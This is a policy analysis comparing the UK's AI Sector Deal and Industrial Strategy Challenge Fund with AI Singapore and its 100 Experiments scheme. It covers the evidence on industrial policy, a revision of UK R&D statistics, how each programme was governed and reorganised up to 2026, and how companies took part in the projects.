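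The European Union has tried this on a large scale. Its Horizon research programmes have awarded about €110 billion since 2014, mostly to multinational groups, typically of about 20 organisations. Fuest and colleagues examined nearly 12,000 companies that had each taken part in one Horizon project. In the joint projects, companies' revenue rose during the grant, which usually lasted three or four years, and then fell back. About 15% of all Horizon money for companies went to consultancies and other support firms, some of which specialise in winning European grants.

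This result doesn't prove that joint projects fail. The researchers treat it as a correlation because they had no near-miss applicants to compare with the joint projects. They also measured the participants' own revenue, which misses much of the benefit if a project is meant to produce knowledge that others can use.

The source of the money also affects who gets to use the results. Howell and four colleagues followed researchers at 22 US universities whose federal funding had fallen. These researchers became nearly half as likely to start a high-tech company and twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent, and they published less. The economists attribute this partly to a shift towards private funders, who use contracts to keep control of the results. A programme that counts industry contributions as a success may therefore lose some of the spillovers that justified it, unless it also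 sets rules on publication and ownership.

### Whether officials choose well

All these arguments assume that officials can pick suitable firms and topics, and many economists doubt that they can. Fuest and colleagues blame the weak results of Horizon's joint projects mainly on the topics, which the European Commission, national governments and business bargain over. One call for battery research allowed only two existing battery types and four existing manufacturing processes. Companies that already made such batteries were probably working on those problems anyway.

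The US Air Force's experience suggests that letting firms decide what to propose could be a remedy. The Air Force had long invited small firms to solve narrowly defined problems, such as replacing the silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need. Howell and colleagues found that winning an open competition raised a firm's chances of selling its technology to the military and of attracting venture capital, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either.

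Open awards did better partly because open calls attracted younger firms, but they also did better among firms that had applied to both kinds of call. This is a reason for caution about programmes like the Challenge Fund, where the government chose the problem first, although a programme that sets a broad problem and lets applicants choose the method is closer to the open model.

Clear rules also seem to work better than political judgement. The CMA describes an Italian investment subsidy programme in which firms that narrowly qualified increased investment by 39% and employment by 17% over six years. Firms favoured by local politicians created fewer jobs for the money, and the researchers estimated that relying on political discretion instead of fixed rules would have cost 55% more.

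The CMA's own results are less encouraging. Its economists compared industries across OECD countries before and after governments increased spending on them. Governments had tended to choose industries that were already more productive, which makes industrial policy look more effective than it is. After the economists adjusted for this, extra spending worth 1% of GDP was followed by a rise of only about 0.25% in the targeted industries' productivity. Employment, investment and research did not change measurably. The results were also weaker in services than in manufacturing, which is discouraging for AI programmes that started with finance, law and insurance.

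The study covers only about two years after each change, and industry-wide data can't show the effects of small programmes. The new public money in the UK's AI deal came to about 0.003% of GDP a year, so these data wouldn't show its effect even if every project succeeded.

Tax credits had the largest effect, about ten times that of most other measures. They let firms choose their own projects, which avoids the problem of officials choosing badly. The CMA warns that some of the difference may arise because growing firms tend to get tax credits while struggling firms get rescues. Tax credits also don't train PhD students or help firms start doing research for the first time, which a programme can do.

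### Fear of falling behind, and the 10% forecast

UK ministers relied heavily on their warning that other countries would "seize the advantage", and hoped to make the UK "a global leader". The warning is a good argument for speed if an early lead lasts and the programme is large enough to affect who leads. A lead might last, for example, because the first firms gather data, staff and customers that later ones can't match.

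Neither condition clearly holds for a technology that crosses borders easily. A country can gain a great deal from AI invented elsewhere, and a bigger share of an industry is not always worth the cost. According to research cited by the CMA, China's shipbuilding subsidies increased its share of the world market but also led to low returns and idle shipyards. The best counterargument is that relying on foreign suppliers for an important technology carries its own risks, but that is a security argument, and a programme designed for security would differ from one designed for growth.

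Singapore's more modest aim of building niches is easier to defend, because a small programme can make a difference in a small field. Officials did not name the niches, but AI Singapore's first sectors (finance, healthcare and city management) were the obvious candidates.

PwC had forecast that AI would raise GDP by 10% in 2030, which would be worth £210 billion a year in an economy of about £2.1 trillion. Getting there from 2017 would take about 0.7 percentage points of growth every year for 13 years, on top of whatever growth would have happened without AI.

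Even if the forecast is right, it is of little use in judging the deal. It covers the effect of AI as a whole, including products that British firms would buy from abroad, and doesn't show how much of that effect depends on public spending. If the deal secured a thousandth of the gain, that would be £210 million a year, which would add up to more than the £317 million of newly allocated public money within two years. The same reasoning would support a deal ten times the size, or one with different contents.

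The forecast assumed widespread adoption of AI, so it was an argument for helping ordinary firms use it. But about two-thirds of the new public money went to research and doctoral training, including robotics.

### How aims become targets

To pursue industry adoption, one of its aims, Singapore set a target of 100 "meaningful" projects and proofs of concept, a number its programme could control. Anyone can check such a target, and it is clear who is responsible for meeting it.

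This measure is weak because it counts activity, so a three-month trial that the company then drops counts as much as a system that thousands of people use every day. Managers who are behind schedule have a reason to pick quick, easy projects, including ones that companies would have paid for themselves. The word "meaningful" was presumably meant to prevent this, but IMDA didn't define it. A better measure would be the number of systems still in use two years later, or the number of companies that went on to hire their own AI staff. IMDA also mentioned the aim of moving more traffic at peak hours, which the city could have measured directly, but set no figure for it.

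The UK had the opposite problem. The deal's main number was the Industrial Strategy's target of raising total public and private spending on research and development (R&D) to 2.4% of GDP by 2027. On the statistics of the time, the UK spent about 1.7%, so it needed roughly £15 billion more a year. The deal's £63 million a year of new public money was about 0.4% of that gap. The country could therefore have met or missed the target whether or not the AI programme succeeded. R&D spending is also a cost, so a country that meets such a target may still gain little from it.

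The statistics then changed. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated business R&D from a survey of about 5,400 firms. The tax authority's figures, which came from firms that claimed R&D tax credits, were higher and growing faster. The ONS had already warned in the 2019 edition of *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* that better methods could raise its estimates. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) described the fault as "undercoverage" of small and medium-sized firms.

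In September 2022 the ONS published an interim correction that raised its estimates of business R&D from £25.2 billion to £40.2 billion for 2018, and from £26.9 billion to £43.0 billion for 2020. These figures come from *Revised business R&D statistics* (2022) by the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding. A separate revision added about £4.9 billion for universities, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *R&D in UK economic strategy*. By November the ONS put total R&D in 2020 at £61.8 billion.

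Rathbone and d'Angelo (2022), in *The implications of revised R&D levels for policy and advocacy*, estimated that, on the revised figures, R&D was 2.7% of GDP in both 2018 and 2019, and 2.9% in 2020. Nature gave a lower figure of 2.4% for 2020, but R&D spending of £61.8 billion in an economy of about £2.1 trillion is closer to 2.9%. The UK had therefore probably passed its 2027 target by 2018, the year it announced the AI deal. Research Professional News wrote in *Office for National Statistics review finds £15 billion more spent on R&D* that the government might now reach its targets "without doing much else".

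The figures have continued to move, as the table shows.

| Year measured | R&D as a share of GDP, earlier figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 1.71% | 2.7% |
| 2022 | 2.77% | 2.69% |
| 2023 | 2.64% | 2.72% |
| 2024 | 2.71% | – |

The 2019 row compares the old-method figure reported by Nature with Rathbone and d'Angelo's estimate. The other rows come from successive ONS releases, the latest from August 2026. That release leaves out figures from before 2022 because they are not accredited official statistics. No single accredited series runs from the year the government set the target to the year it falls due.

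A ratio to GDP can mislead even when the data are sound. R&D spending rose by £3.6 billion in 2024, but its share of GDP fell slightly because of changes in GDP. In 2020 the share jumped as the economy shrank in the pandemic.

CaSE concluded from the revision that public money must bring in more private R&D than earlier models had suggested, but a higher total alone doesn't show this. The newly counted research was already taking place, and the conclusion depends on how much private spending changes when public spending does. If the 5 to 6% response that Moretti and colleagues measured also applied to the UK's newly counted firms, each public pound would bring in more private money than previously estimated, but nobody has shown that it does.

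The target had a weak basis from the start. CaSE traces the 2.4% to the OECD average of the time, which had risen to nearly 2.7% by 2022, so the UK was aiming for an average that was itself rising and using a faulty measure to track its progress. If ministers had wanted the same increase of 0.7 percentage points after the revision put the starting point at 2.7%, they would have needed a new target of about 3.4%, well above even the 3% that the Industrial Strategy had set for the longer term.

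## Choosing who runs the programme

Singapore chose a single organisation to run its programme, while the UK used a group of new and existing bodies. This choice determines who holds the money, who decides what to fund, who reports to whom, and who can close a failing part.

### One programme in Singapore

The National Research Foundation held the money and had promised only a maximum, so it could pay less. AI Singapore had its own staff under its executive chairman, Ho Teck Hua, who kept his post at the National University of Singapore. IMDA named Ho and Tan Kok Yam, a deputy secretary in the Prime Minister's Office, as co-chairs of the management committee. The committee was to include experts from all of Singapore's research institutions.

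The funder and one of the two co-chairs both answered to the Prime Minister's Office, so a decision such as moving money from company projects to fellowships probably required only a few people to agree.

The checks were weaker. Ho co-chaired the committee that oversaw his own work, and he and many other members came from institutions that could hope for research money from the programme. IMDA did not explain how the committee would handle these conflicts of interest. It also announced no review date and no procedure for closing a scheme that wasn't working, although Lee Hsien Loong had asked three months earlier for the courage to close such schemes. The foundation was the main outside check because it could have closed a scheme by withholding money.

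### Several bodies in the UK

None of the three bodies that ministers created for the AI Sector Deal controlled much money. The Office for AI was meant to carry out the deal, while the AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation mainly gave advice. Of the £659 million of public money in the reconstruction above, about £555 million (84%) was for programmes run by UKRI and its research councils. Other parts of government handled the rest, which was for computing in schools and technology in public services.

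*Impact Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (Puri, Urwick and colleagues, 2025) describes UKRI's own chain of command for the Challenge Fund. UKRI and the business ministry chose the problems, or "Challenges", which eventually numbered 20. Each had a director from industry, a programme board and advisers, and a steering board oversaw the whole fund. The deal's money for robotics and its money for AI in services belonged to separate Challenges.

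The AI Council had 19 members, including Wendy Hall and executives from companies such as DeepMind and Mastercard. The UK government's *AI Council* describes it as a "non-statutory" committee, meaning that no law established it and ministers could end it at any time. Two ministers confirmed its members, who spoke for themselves, not their employers. It concentrated on public understanding, skills and data sharing rather than research funding, the largest part of the deal.

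The Office for AI formally reported to the Council but also served as its secretariat, so the Council relied on support from the body it was overseeing. The Council could tell ministers if part of the deal was failing, but it could not stop that part. UKRI could end a project, and a minister could end a scheme in their own ministry. Moving money from a weak part of the deal to a strong one would often have required ministries, and probably the Treasury, to agree.

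| | AI Singapore, 2017 | AI Sector Deal, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who held the money | National Research Foundation | Mostly UKRI; ministries held the rest |
| Who decided | Executive chairman, under a management committee | UKRI and its reviewers; UKRI and the business ministry for Challenges |
| Who reported to whom | Executive chairman to the committee he co-chaired, with the foundation as funder | Office for AI to the AI Council and ministers; UKRI to the business ministry |
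| Who could stop a failing part | The foundation, by withholding money | UKRI or a ministry, each for its own part |

### What speaks for each design

In Singapore, a company that wanted help with AI had an obvious place to go, and the government had one chairman to hold responsible. A single organisation can also keep what its staff learn. Its engineers should become more useful with each company project, which matters when specialists are scarce. The main risk is that a poor choice of leader affects the whole programme.

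The UK's design made better use of what the country already had. UKRI's councils had long experience of choosing among research proposals, and a new AI agency would have needed years to find its own network of reviewers. Ministers also kept advice on ethics apart from the office that promoted AI, which gave the advisers less reason to play down problems. Trouble in one part did not have to spread, either. The Council started late, but universities were still able to recruit their first doctoral students. (This also suggests that the spending didn't depend much on the Council.)

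Size explains some of the difference. Singapore could represent every research institution on one committee because it has so few. The UK has well over a hundred universities, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own education systems. A UK committee on the Singapore model would have been too large to make decisions effectively.

But size doesn't explain why the Office for AI had so little control over money. Ministers could have given it its own budget, or the right to propose transfers between parts of the deal, without putting every university on a committee. Singapore's size also has a drawback. Few people in a small country know the field well, so the same ones tend to be funders, recipients and overseers.

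### What became of the UK bodies

Six prime ministers led the UK between April 2018 and July 2026. The first, Theresa May, introduced the AI Sector Deal, and later governments replaced most of the bodies associated with it.

Theresa May's government set up the Industrial Strategy Council in 2018 as an independent group to assess whether the strategy was working. Boris Johnson's government closed the council in 2021, the year it replaced the Industrial Strategy with the Plan for Growth. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal*, published in May 2021, listed doctoral centres, fellowships, guides for public buyers of AI and many other outputs. This was the government's account of its own work, and it did not compare progress with the deal's original timetable.

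The AI Council lasted longer and had some influence. In January 2021 it published an *AI Roadmap* with recommendations for a national strategy, and the government produced a National AI Strategy later that year. Demos and GovAI (2024) give this document its own heading in their history of UK policy, directly after the 2017 Industrial Strategy.

In 2023 Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which fixed a weakness of the 2018 design by bringing AI policy together in one ministry. The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The UK government said that the members' terms were ending and that DSIT would consult a wider group of experts. A minister, Paul Scully, repeated this explanation that October in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), and added that DSIT wanted more diverse advice.

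The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closed at about the same time. One member told The Record that the board heard the news at short notice around August. In future, officials would call on individual experts from a pool as needed.

A pool of experts can cover more subjects than a board, perhaps at lower cost, but its members give advice only when officials ask. A standing council can publish a report that ministers didn't request, and outsiders can read its minutes. After the Council closed, Hall, who had co-written the 2017 review behind the deal, told a parliamentary committee that former members no longer received updates. As a result, Hall said, "I could not tell you whether there is a functioning AI strategy," according to a UK Parliament transcript.

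In February 2024 the government stopped using the name "Office for AI". UKAuthority reported the official reason, that AI had become central to DSIT's wider work. The UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* now describes the Office as part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate, a team that ministers said they were strengthening. On 6 February 2024 the government also renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, to emphasise tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly (UK government, 2024).

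Poor performance is not among these official reasons. The UK closed or absorbed all three of the deal's new bodies without publishing a judgement on whether they had worked, so the designer of the next programme has little to learn from.

#### The 2025 strategy and the end of DSIT

The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept DSIT and enlarged it, intending it to become the government's centre of digital expertise (DSIT, 2024). DSIT took over several units from the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates government. These included the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for public services. In January 2025 the government responded to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which set the direction of AI policy before the new industrial strategy.

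The Modern Industrial Strategy followed in June 2025. It is a ten-year plan for eight sectors, including digital and technologies, where AI is one of the government's priorities. The government included AI in a wider sector plan instead of making a separate deal with the AI industry, alongside the measures in the action plan, such as more public computing power and special zones for data centres. The government also created a new Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, four years after its predecessor closed the old council. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) and the one-year update now carry withdrawal notices.

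DSIT was responsible for much of this work until July 2026, 13 months after the new strategy, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke it up. Science and innovation went to an expanded business ministry, and digital government to the culture ministry. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’ on first day* reported that the Cabinet Office would take over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A new AI Taskforce would work from an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

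The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* presents the reorganisation as a way to build a stronger and more strategic centre. This view has some merit, because the new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and had already been a junior minister in DSIT, so some experience was kept. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* describes his post as a joint one between the Cabinet Office and the business ministry. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* adds that science policy may do more for growth if the same ministry handles both.

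Dunlop calls the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay alignment and lost working time. DSIT lacked influence at first and had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation. Dunlop also points out that neither of Narayan's two ministries has the government's digital service, which now includes the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. That team has belonged to three ministries in about two years.

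It is too early to tell who is right. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, expected "a period of policy flux" (Times Higher Education, *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*, 2026). DSIT was also still reforming research funding when it closed. But Dunlop concedes that most of DSIT's functions returned to where they were before 2023, so officials have some experience of the arrangement.

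| Body | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial Strategy Council | Ministers wound it up in 2021 and created a successor before the 2025 strategy |
| AI Council | Held its last meeting on 21 June 2023 |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Lost its advisory board in 2023 and its name in February 2024 |
| Office for AI | Became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate; the separate name ended in February 2024 |
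| DSIT | Opened in 2023; Burnham broke it up in July 2026 |
| UKRI | Still distributes research funding; science and innovation policy has moved from the business ministry to DSIT and back |

The bodies that vanished had mostly advised or coordinated. UKRI, which has a legal basis and a budget, remained through every change of government.

### How Singapore's arrangements changed

Ho led AI Singapore for nine years. Christian Wolfrum took over as executive chairman on 1 July 2026, according to MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026). Wolfrum is provost of Nanyang Technological University and deputy to Ho, who became the university's president while leading AI Singapore. Berita Harian's *Provos NTU Ketuai AI Singapura Mulai 1 Julai* (2026) reported that Ho would remain president.

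This makes a sudden change of direction unlikely. Wolfrum also has experience from outside Singapore, having helped establish Switzerland's national AI institute while at the university ETH Zurich. But the appointment does not make AI Singapore's leadership any more independent of the universities that compete for research money.

The government bodies around AI Singapore have changed much more. MDDI now lists itself, IMDA and the National Research Foundation as the three public bodies behind the programme. MDDI has taken over the role of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, and the list no longer includes the Economic Development Board, SGInnovate or the public healthcare technology company. Singapore is also merging its two agencies for jobs and skills.

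Singapore's strategies changed too. The government published its first national AI strategy in November 2019, built around five national projects in areas such as freight, border clearance and chronic disease. Lawrence Wong, who became prime minister the following year, launched a second in December 2023. It had ten "enablers", or areas for action, including research, talent, data and computing power. In May 2026 MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) kept all ten but gave each a new priority and renamed one. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, wrote in the foreword to the full update that the vision "remains unchanged".

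The largest change came in February 2026, when Wong set up a National AI Council, which he chairs. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1*, six other ministers sit on it, those responsible for trade, health, digital development, manpower, national development and transport. The council can commission "AI Missions", each meant to solve a defined problem across a whole industry, and can free up money and change regulations for them. The first missions are in advanced manufacturing, connectivity (mainly transport and logistics), finance and healthcare. Finance and healthcare were also among AI Singapore's three starting sectors in 2017.

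Officials who hold several posts link these bodies. Chng Kai Fong is the top civil servant at MDDI and also holds the Smart Nation and cybersecurity posts in the Prime Minister's Office. In April 2026 he became deputy chairman of the Economic Development Board, "to coordinate Singapore's AI efforts", according to EDB's *Board changes at the Singapore Economic Development Board*. Gan Kim Yong is deputy prime minister, a member of the new council and chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator. Low (2026) reported in *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance* that Gan announced three finance missions in November, on financial crime, access to finance and safe transactions by AI agents.

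Singapore has moved some way towards the UK's original design. AI Singapore is now one of several organisations. Manufacturing has had its own AI centre since 2024 and construction since 2026, and the government plans further research centres in public institutes. The government therefore needed a body to coordinate them.

The two AI councils have little in common except the name. The UK's members were outside experts who advised as individuals. Singapore's are ministers with budgets and regulatory powers, so they can act on what they agree. As members of the government, they are also less likely to criticise it. Burnham decided to move AI strategy closer to the prime minister only five months after Wong did, but Wong added a council on top of existing ministries, while Burnham broke up a ministry.

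### Policy shifts and the Challenge Fund

The best evidence on how instability affected the UK programme comes from the Challenge Fund, although most of its Challenges were not about AI. UKRI commissioned the research institute RAND Europe and the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the fund. In their final impact report, Puri and colleagues write that shifts in government policy and the lack of a long-term industrial strategy created uncertainty, especially in sectors where products take many years to develop. Some Challenges struggled to adapt as ministries and priorities changed, and participants were unsure whether support would last. When the Industrial Strategy Council closed, the fund also lost its only regular platform for presenting results.

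The report doesn't quantify this damage. The evaluators used reports from individual Challenges, interviews and surveys, and some survey questions had only nine respondents from the fund and nine from industry. UKRI and the people it funds also have an interest in longer and more predictable funding. Their complaints are plausible, but we can't tell from them how many projects would have succeeded under a steadier government.

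The fund's last group of Challenges finished by March 2025, under the fifth prime minister since the fund began. By then, companies and other private investors had put in £6.25 billion, against a target of £2.82 billion. They might have invested without the fund, but political turnover clearly didn't stop them from taking part. A signed grant agreement normally continues when a minister leaves. Political uncertainty matters more at the end of a grant, when a firm has to decide whether to build a factory or apply for approval without knowing whether the government is still interested.

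Some of the fund's problems came more from giving 20 Challenges their own management than from politics, and would have arisen even under a single prime minister. The Challenges measured economic and environmental results in different ways, so the evaluators often couldn't add them up for the whole fund. Firms and universities spent months negotiating contracts that a central office could have standardised.

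Puri and colleagues recommend awards of five to seven years for large projects, with reviews along the way and further money only for projects that pass. Awards of this length would span at least one election, and failing projects could still lose their funding, provided that the reviewers are independent of the people who chose the projects.

They also advise future funds to present their results in terms of the government's current priorities, such as regional growth or cutting emissions. This advice is more doubtful. It may well help a programme survive, but if managers redescribe the programme's purpose after every election, it becomes hard to judge whether the programme achieved its original purpose.

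### Whether continuity explains Singapore's results

Continuity may not explain why Singapore did well, although people often argue that it succeeded because it kept its programme while the UK kept reorganising. The International Science Council (2026) credits strong institutions and consistent money from the National Research Foundation with underpinning AI in Singapore. Tech Edition's *Champions of AI and Singapore’s national blueprint for long-term competitiveness* sees the new National AI Council as a sign of continuity, but the council began in 2026, so it can't have caused earlier results.

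The first part of the argument is broadly true. AI Singapore had one chairman and one main funder for nine years, and the same party governed throughout. But the contrast with the UK is smaller than this suggests, because Singapore also reorganised its ministries, changed its prime minister and produced a new strategy or update every two to four years. The UK kept its main research funder, and every government since 2017 has wanted more AI research and wider use of AI. The UK was much less stable in the bodies meant to connect the parts.

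The results are harder to establish. MDDI, one of the bodies behind the programme, credits AI Singapore with more than 300 projects and close to 500 trained engineers. These figures measure activity, as did the original target of 100 projects. They also don't show how many projects a less stable programme would have completed with the same money.

Even if the results are good, factors other than continuity could explain them. AI Singapore had more public money per person than the UK deal. Singapore is a single city, where a chairman can know most of the people involved, and its government has long experience of attracting foreign companies. Two countries are too few to separate these causes. Good results could also have led to continuity, since governments tend to keep programmes that seem to be working and reorganise those that disappoint.

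Continuity can also do harm. A stable government can keep a weak programme going for a decade if no one outside the programme has a reason to examine it closely, so a programme that survives is not necessarily a good one.

Comparisons within each country would be more informative. In the UK, researchers could compare how many products reached the market from Challenges that lost their sponsoring ministry or policy halfway through and from similar Challenges that didn't. In Singapore, they would need AI Singapore's spending for each year since 2017, the number of projects that companies still use, and a list of the schemes that the National Research Foundation ended early and why. An empty list after nine years would be a reason to doubt the oversight, because some of the more than 300 AI projects must have failed.

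## Funding AI projects in companies

Singapore and the UK both funded AI projects in companies, but they differed in who chose the problem. In Singapore, a company brought its own problem to AI Singapore, whose engineers usually built a first working product for it. The company could have that product in about a year. Under the UK's Challenge Fund, the government chose the problem first, and a British company that had suggested one could wait two years for a grant offer.

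### Singapore's 100 Experiments

AI Singapore's scheme, 100 Experiments (100E), aimed for 100 projects. Laurence Liew, the director in charge, explained the idea in *Can't find local AI talent?* (2017), an article from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Smaller companies could not match the salaries that Google and Facebook paid, so AI Singapore would pair these companies with university researchers who already worked on the relevant kind of AI. The researchers had to deliver a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use, instead of an academic paper.

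OpenGov Asia reported in March 2018 that, to qualify, a problem had to be one that no ready-made product could solve but that existing AI techniques could solve with limited research. This rule kept AI Singapore from competing with software sellers and excluded open-ended research. It did not exclude problems that a private consultancy could have solved for a fee, so it was only a partial test of whether a company needed public help.

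A company now goes through roughly these steps:

1. AI Singapore checks whether the company is ready, using an index with four levels from "AI unaware" to "AI competent", and helps it define the problem.
2. The company submits a proposal with sample data. The review typically takes two months, according to AI Singapore's *How long does it take for my proposal to be approved?*
3. A committee that meets seven or eight times a year accepts or rejects the proposal.
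4. A project manager, engineers and apprentices clean the company's data and train a simple model to see whether the idea works. They try it out early in the company's own test systems, then spend the remaining time improving it.
5. The team documents the software, hands it over and trains the company's staff to run it. The company can also hire the apprentices.

AI Singapore took on apprentices because it was short of staff. When it accepted the target of 100 projects, the team had four engineers and data scientists. According to AI Singapore's *Reflecting on 5 Years of AIAP's Growth and Impact*, the first recruitment round brought in more than 300 applications, only ten of them from Singaporeans, and the team hired one of the ten. Liew's team therefore began training its own engineers on the companies' projects.

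#### How the terms changed

By January 2024 the scheme had an industry track, on which AI Singapore's own engineers did the work, and a research track, on which a university or public institute did it. The table combines the original terms with those in AI Singapore's *FAQs* and the current ones in its *100 Experiments*.

| | 2017 to 2018 | Industry track, January 2024 | Research track, January 2024 | 2026 |
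| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest grant | S$250,000 | S$180,000 | S$330,000 | S$150,000 |
| Length | 9 to 18 months | 7 months of work in a 9-month collaboration | 12 to 18 months | 6 months |
| Company's cash | Part of an equal match | S$54,000 before overheads and tax | At least S$99,000 before overheads and tax | Part of a match |
| Company's staff time | Rest of the match | At least S$126,000 | At least S$231,000 | Rest of the match |
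| Owner of the results | – | Company | Shared, or company if it pays 50% in cash | – |

Liew described the company's share in 2024 as 30% cash and 70% staff time. On the industry track, AI Singapore added overheads and sales tax to the cash portion, raising it by about 40%, from S$54,000 to S$75,816. The total is consistent with 30% for overheads and 8% for tax. Even so, contributing mostly staff time made the scheme easier for companies with little cash and gave their employees a reason to learn how the system worked.

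On the research track, a company that paid the minimum in cash shared ownership of the results with the research institution. It could own them outright by paying another S$66,000 before overheads and tax. On both tracks, the results stayed available for research, which preserved some of the spillover that justifies public money.

The engineers' projects have become smaller and shorter. AI Singapore now also offers a three-month version that ends with a proof of concept and uses two or three engineers instead of four to six. Apprentices work on it through an industry programme that a minister announced in *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxEnterprise 2025* (Tan, 2025). Projects may be getting shorter because the engineers are getting faster with practice, or because AI Singapore is choosing easier problems.

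#### How many projects it completed

In 2020 AI Singapore raised its target from 100 projects to 200. *Becoming an AI First Nation*, a set of slides by Liew (2024), gives three figures for January of that year: 822, 133 and 80. These are most likely the numbers of companies and other organisations engaged, projects approved and projects completed, because AI Singapore's page for the scheme lists its counts in that order. On this reading, about one in six of the organisations that talked to AI Singapore got a project, and 60% of the approved projects were complete.

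AI Singapore had therefore approved more than its original 100 projects but completed fewer, and both numbers were well below 200. Even if every approved project had received the maximum grant of S$330,000, the grants would have totalled S$44 million, less than a third of AI Singapore's original budget. The scheme probably lacked engineers and suitable problems more than it lacked money.

AI Singapore has also given higher counts of its completed AI projects, with "more than 100" in an announcement about a training course and over 300 on its current page for the scheme. If all of these were full 100E projects, completions would have risen from about 13 a year to nearly 90. AI Singapore is more likely to be using a wider definition, which may include, for example, its Short Industry Projects of up to four months. The "more than 300 projects" that MDDI credits to AI Singapore should not be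 compared with the target of 200 unless it is clear what they include.

#### What the projects achieved

KroniKare, a Singapore start-up, worked with AI Singapore on a handheld scanner for chronic wounds, which are common among elderly and diabetic patients. Nurses took about 30 minutes to assess a wound by hand, and only about 2% of Singapore's nurses had specialist training in this. The scanner takes images at several wavelengths and analyses them in 30 seconds, according to *AI Singapore*, an article in Communications of the ACM. KroniKare registered the scanner as a medical device. The article gives no figures on whether patients healed faster.

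According to the same article, AI Singapore had undertaken 50 projects by December 2019, and more than ten were in everyday use. The number in use is a better measure than the number completed, and figures for later years would be useful.

Some of the other sponsors are harder to justify. IBM engineers spent a week checking charts for signs of faults in the company's mainframe computers. AI Singapore's team trained a model on ten years of these charts, and the work now takes an hour, according to AI Singapore's *Accelerating AI with 100E*. But IBM, unlike most Singapore companies, could afford its own AI team. Liew's slides also list Hewlett-Packard and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, as sponsors.

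The insurer Sompo expected its project, a system that flags suspicious claims, to save $200,000 to $300,000 a year by its third year. The largest grant at the scheme's launch was S$250,000. If the project would pay for itself that quickly, Sompo had good reason to fund it alone. The best argument for AI Singapore's support is that it also needed projects to train apprentices on, and large companies have plenty of data.

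About half of the projects were for companies that sell AI products, and the case for funding these is stronger. EM2AI, a spin-off from a Singapore dental group, worked with AI Singapore to build a system that reads dental X-rays and fills in patients' charts. By 2023 more than 150 clinics in Singapore and Malaysia had it, so one grant may have helped many users.

#### Whether the scheme still runs

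AI Singapore still accepts companies in 2026, and public bodies such as Singapore General Hospital and the tax authority have also brought it problems. The scheme is now one of several. In 2025 the government planned up to 500 further projects for 1,000 companies, according to EDB's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* (2025). It also set aside up to S$150 million for an Enterprise Compute Initiative, which gives companies cloud computing credits and advice from providers such as Google and Microsoft so that they can build a first product and their own AI team. In September 2026 the Ministry of Manpower said it was still too early for useful spending figures, in its *Written Answer to PQ on AI Capability Building Support* (2026).

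The Singapore government has also encouraged companies to set up permanent AI centres, and more than 70 have done so. It was concerned that companies in 2023 were mostly trying small projects, like those in 100E.

Liew did not expect the scheme to last in its present form, because companies should be able to do such projects faster and cheaper without AI Singapore as they become more capable. "We must work ourselves out of the job," he told Thian in *AI training needs to move from being product-centred to outcome-driven*. If companies that have finished one project keep coming back for another, the scheme is not making them independent. Liew also doubted that funders should always ask for a large number of projects, or wait six months after a funding cycle to measure results when new AI models appear every other week.

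### The UK's Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund was far larger, with a budget of £3.0 billion for the eight years to March 2025. By January 2021 it was supporting 1,613 projects, ranging from a £24,000 study of virtual reality to a £111 million battery centre in Coventry. The best account of how it worked is *UK Research and Innovation’s management of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (2021) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. The report counts 24 Challenges, including three programmes that followed different rules.

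UKRI and ministers chose Challenges in three rounds. In the third and most elaborate round, the procedure was as follows:

1. UKRI invited companies and universities to suggest Challenges, and received 252 ideas in early 2018.
2. Officials and outside reviewers ranked the ideas in workshops of two to three days. UKRI discussed the remaining 17 with business leaders and academics, and a panel chose ten. The business secretary had the final say.
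3. UKRI wrote a business case for the whole round, and others for the individual Challenges. Officials and then ministers in the business ministry had to approve the case for the round, followed by officials and then ministers in the Treasury.
4. UKRI ran competitions within each Challenge. Up to five experts assessed each application against ten questions.
5. UKRI checked the winners' finances, waited for partners to sign agreements with each other, and sent out grant letters.

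The first round had skipped most of this. Ministers wanted to spend money in the 2017 to 2018 financial year, before UKRI existed, so officials looked for projects that were ready to start and put £283 million into 596 of them from recently finished competitions. *Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (Zakaria, Francombe and colleagues, 2023) calls this "retrofitting" existing investments into the Challenge model. Nobody had chosen these projects to solve a national problem, but the fund may well have paid for work that would not otherwise have happened, since officials had earlier turned some of it down only because money had run out.

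| | First round | Second round | Third round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Challenges started | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | 2019–20 |
| Who suggested Challenges | Business ministry | Funding bodies and ministries | Companies and universities |
| Time to choose and approve them | – | 43 weeks | 72 weeks |
| Small and micro firms' share of participants | 43% | 44% | 31% |

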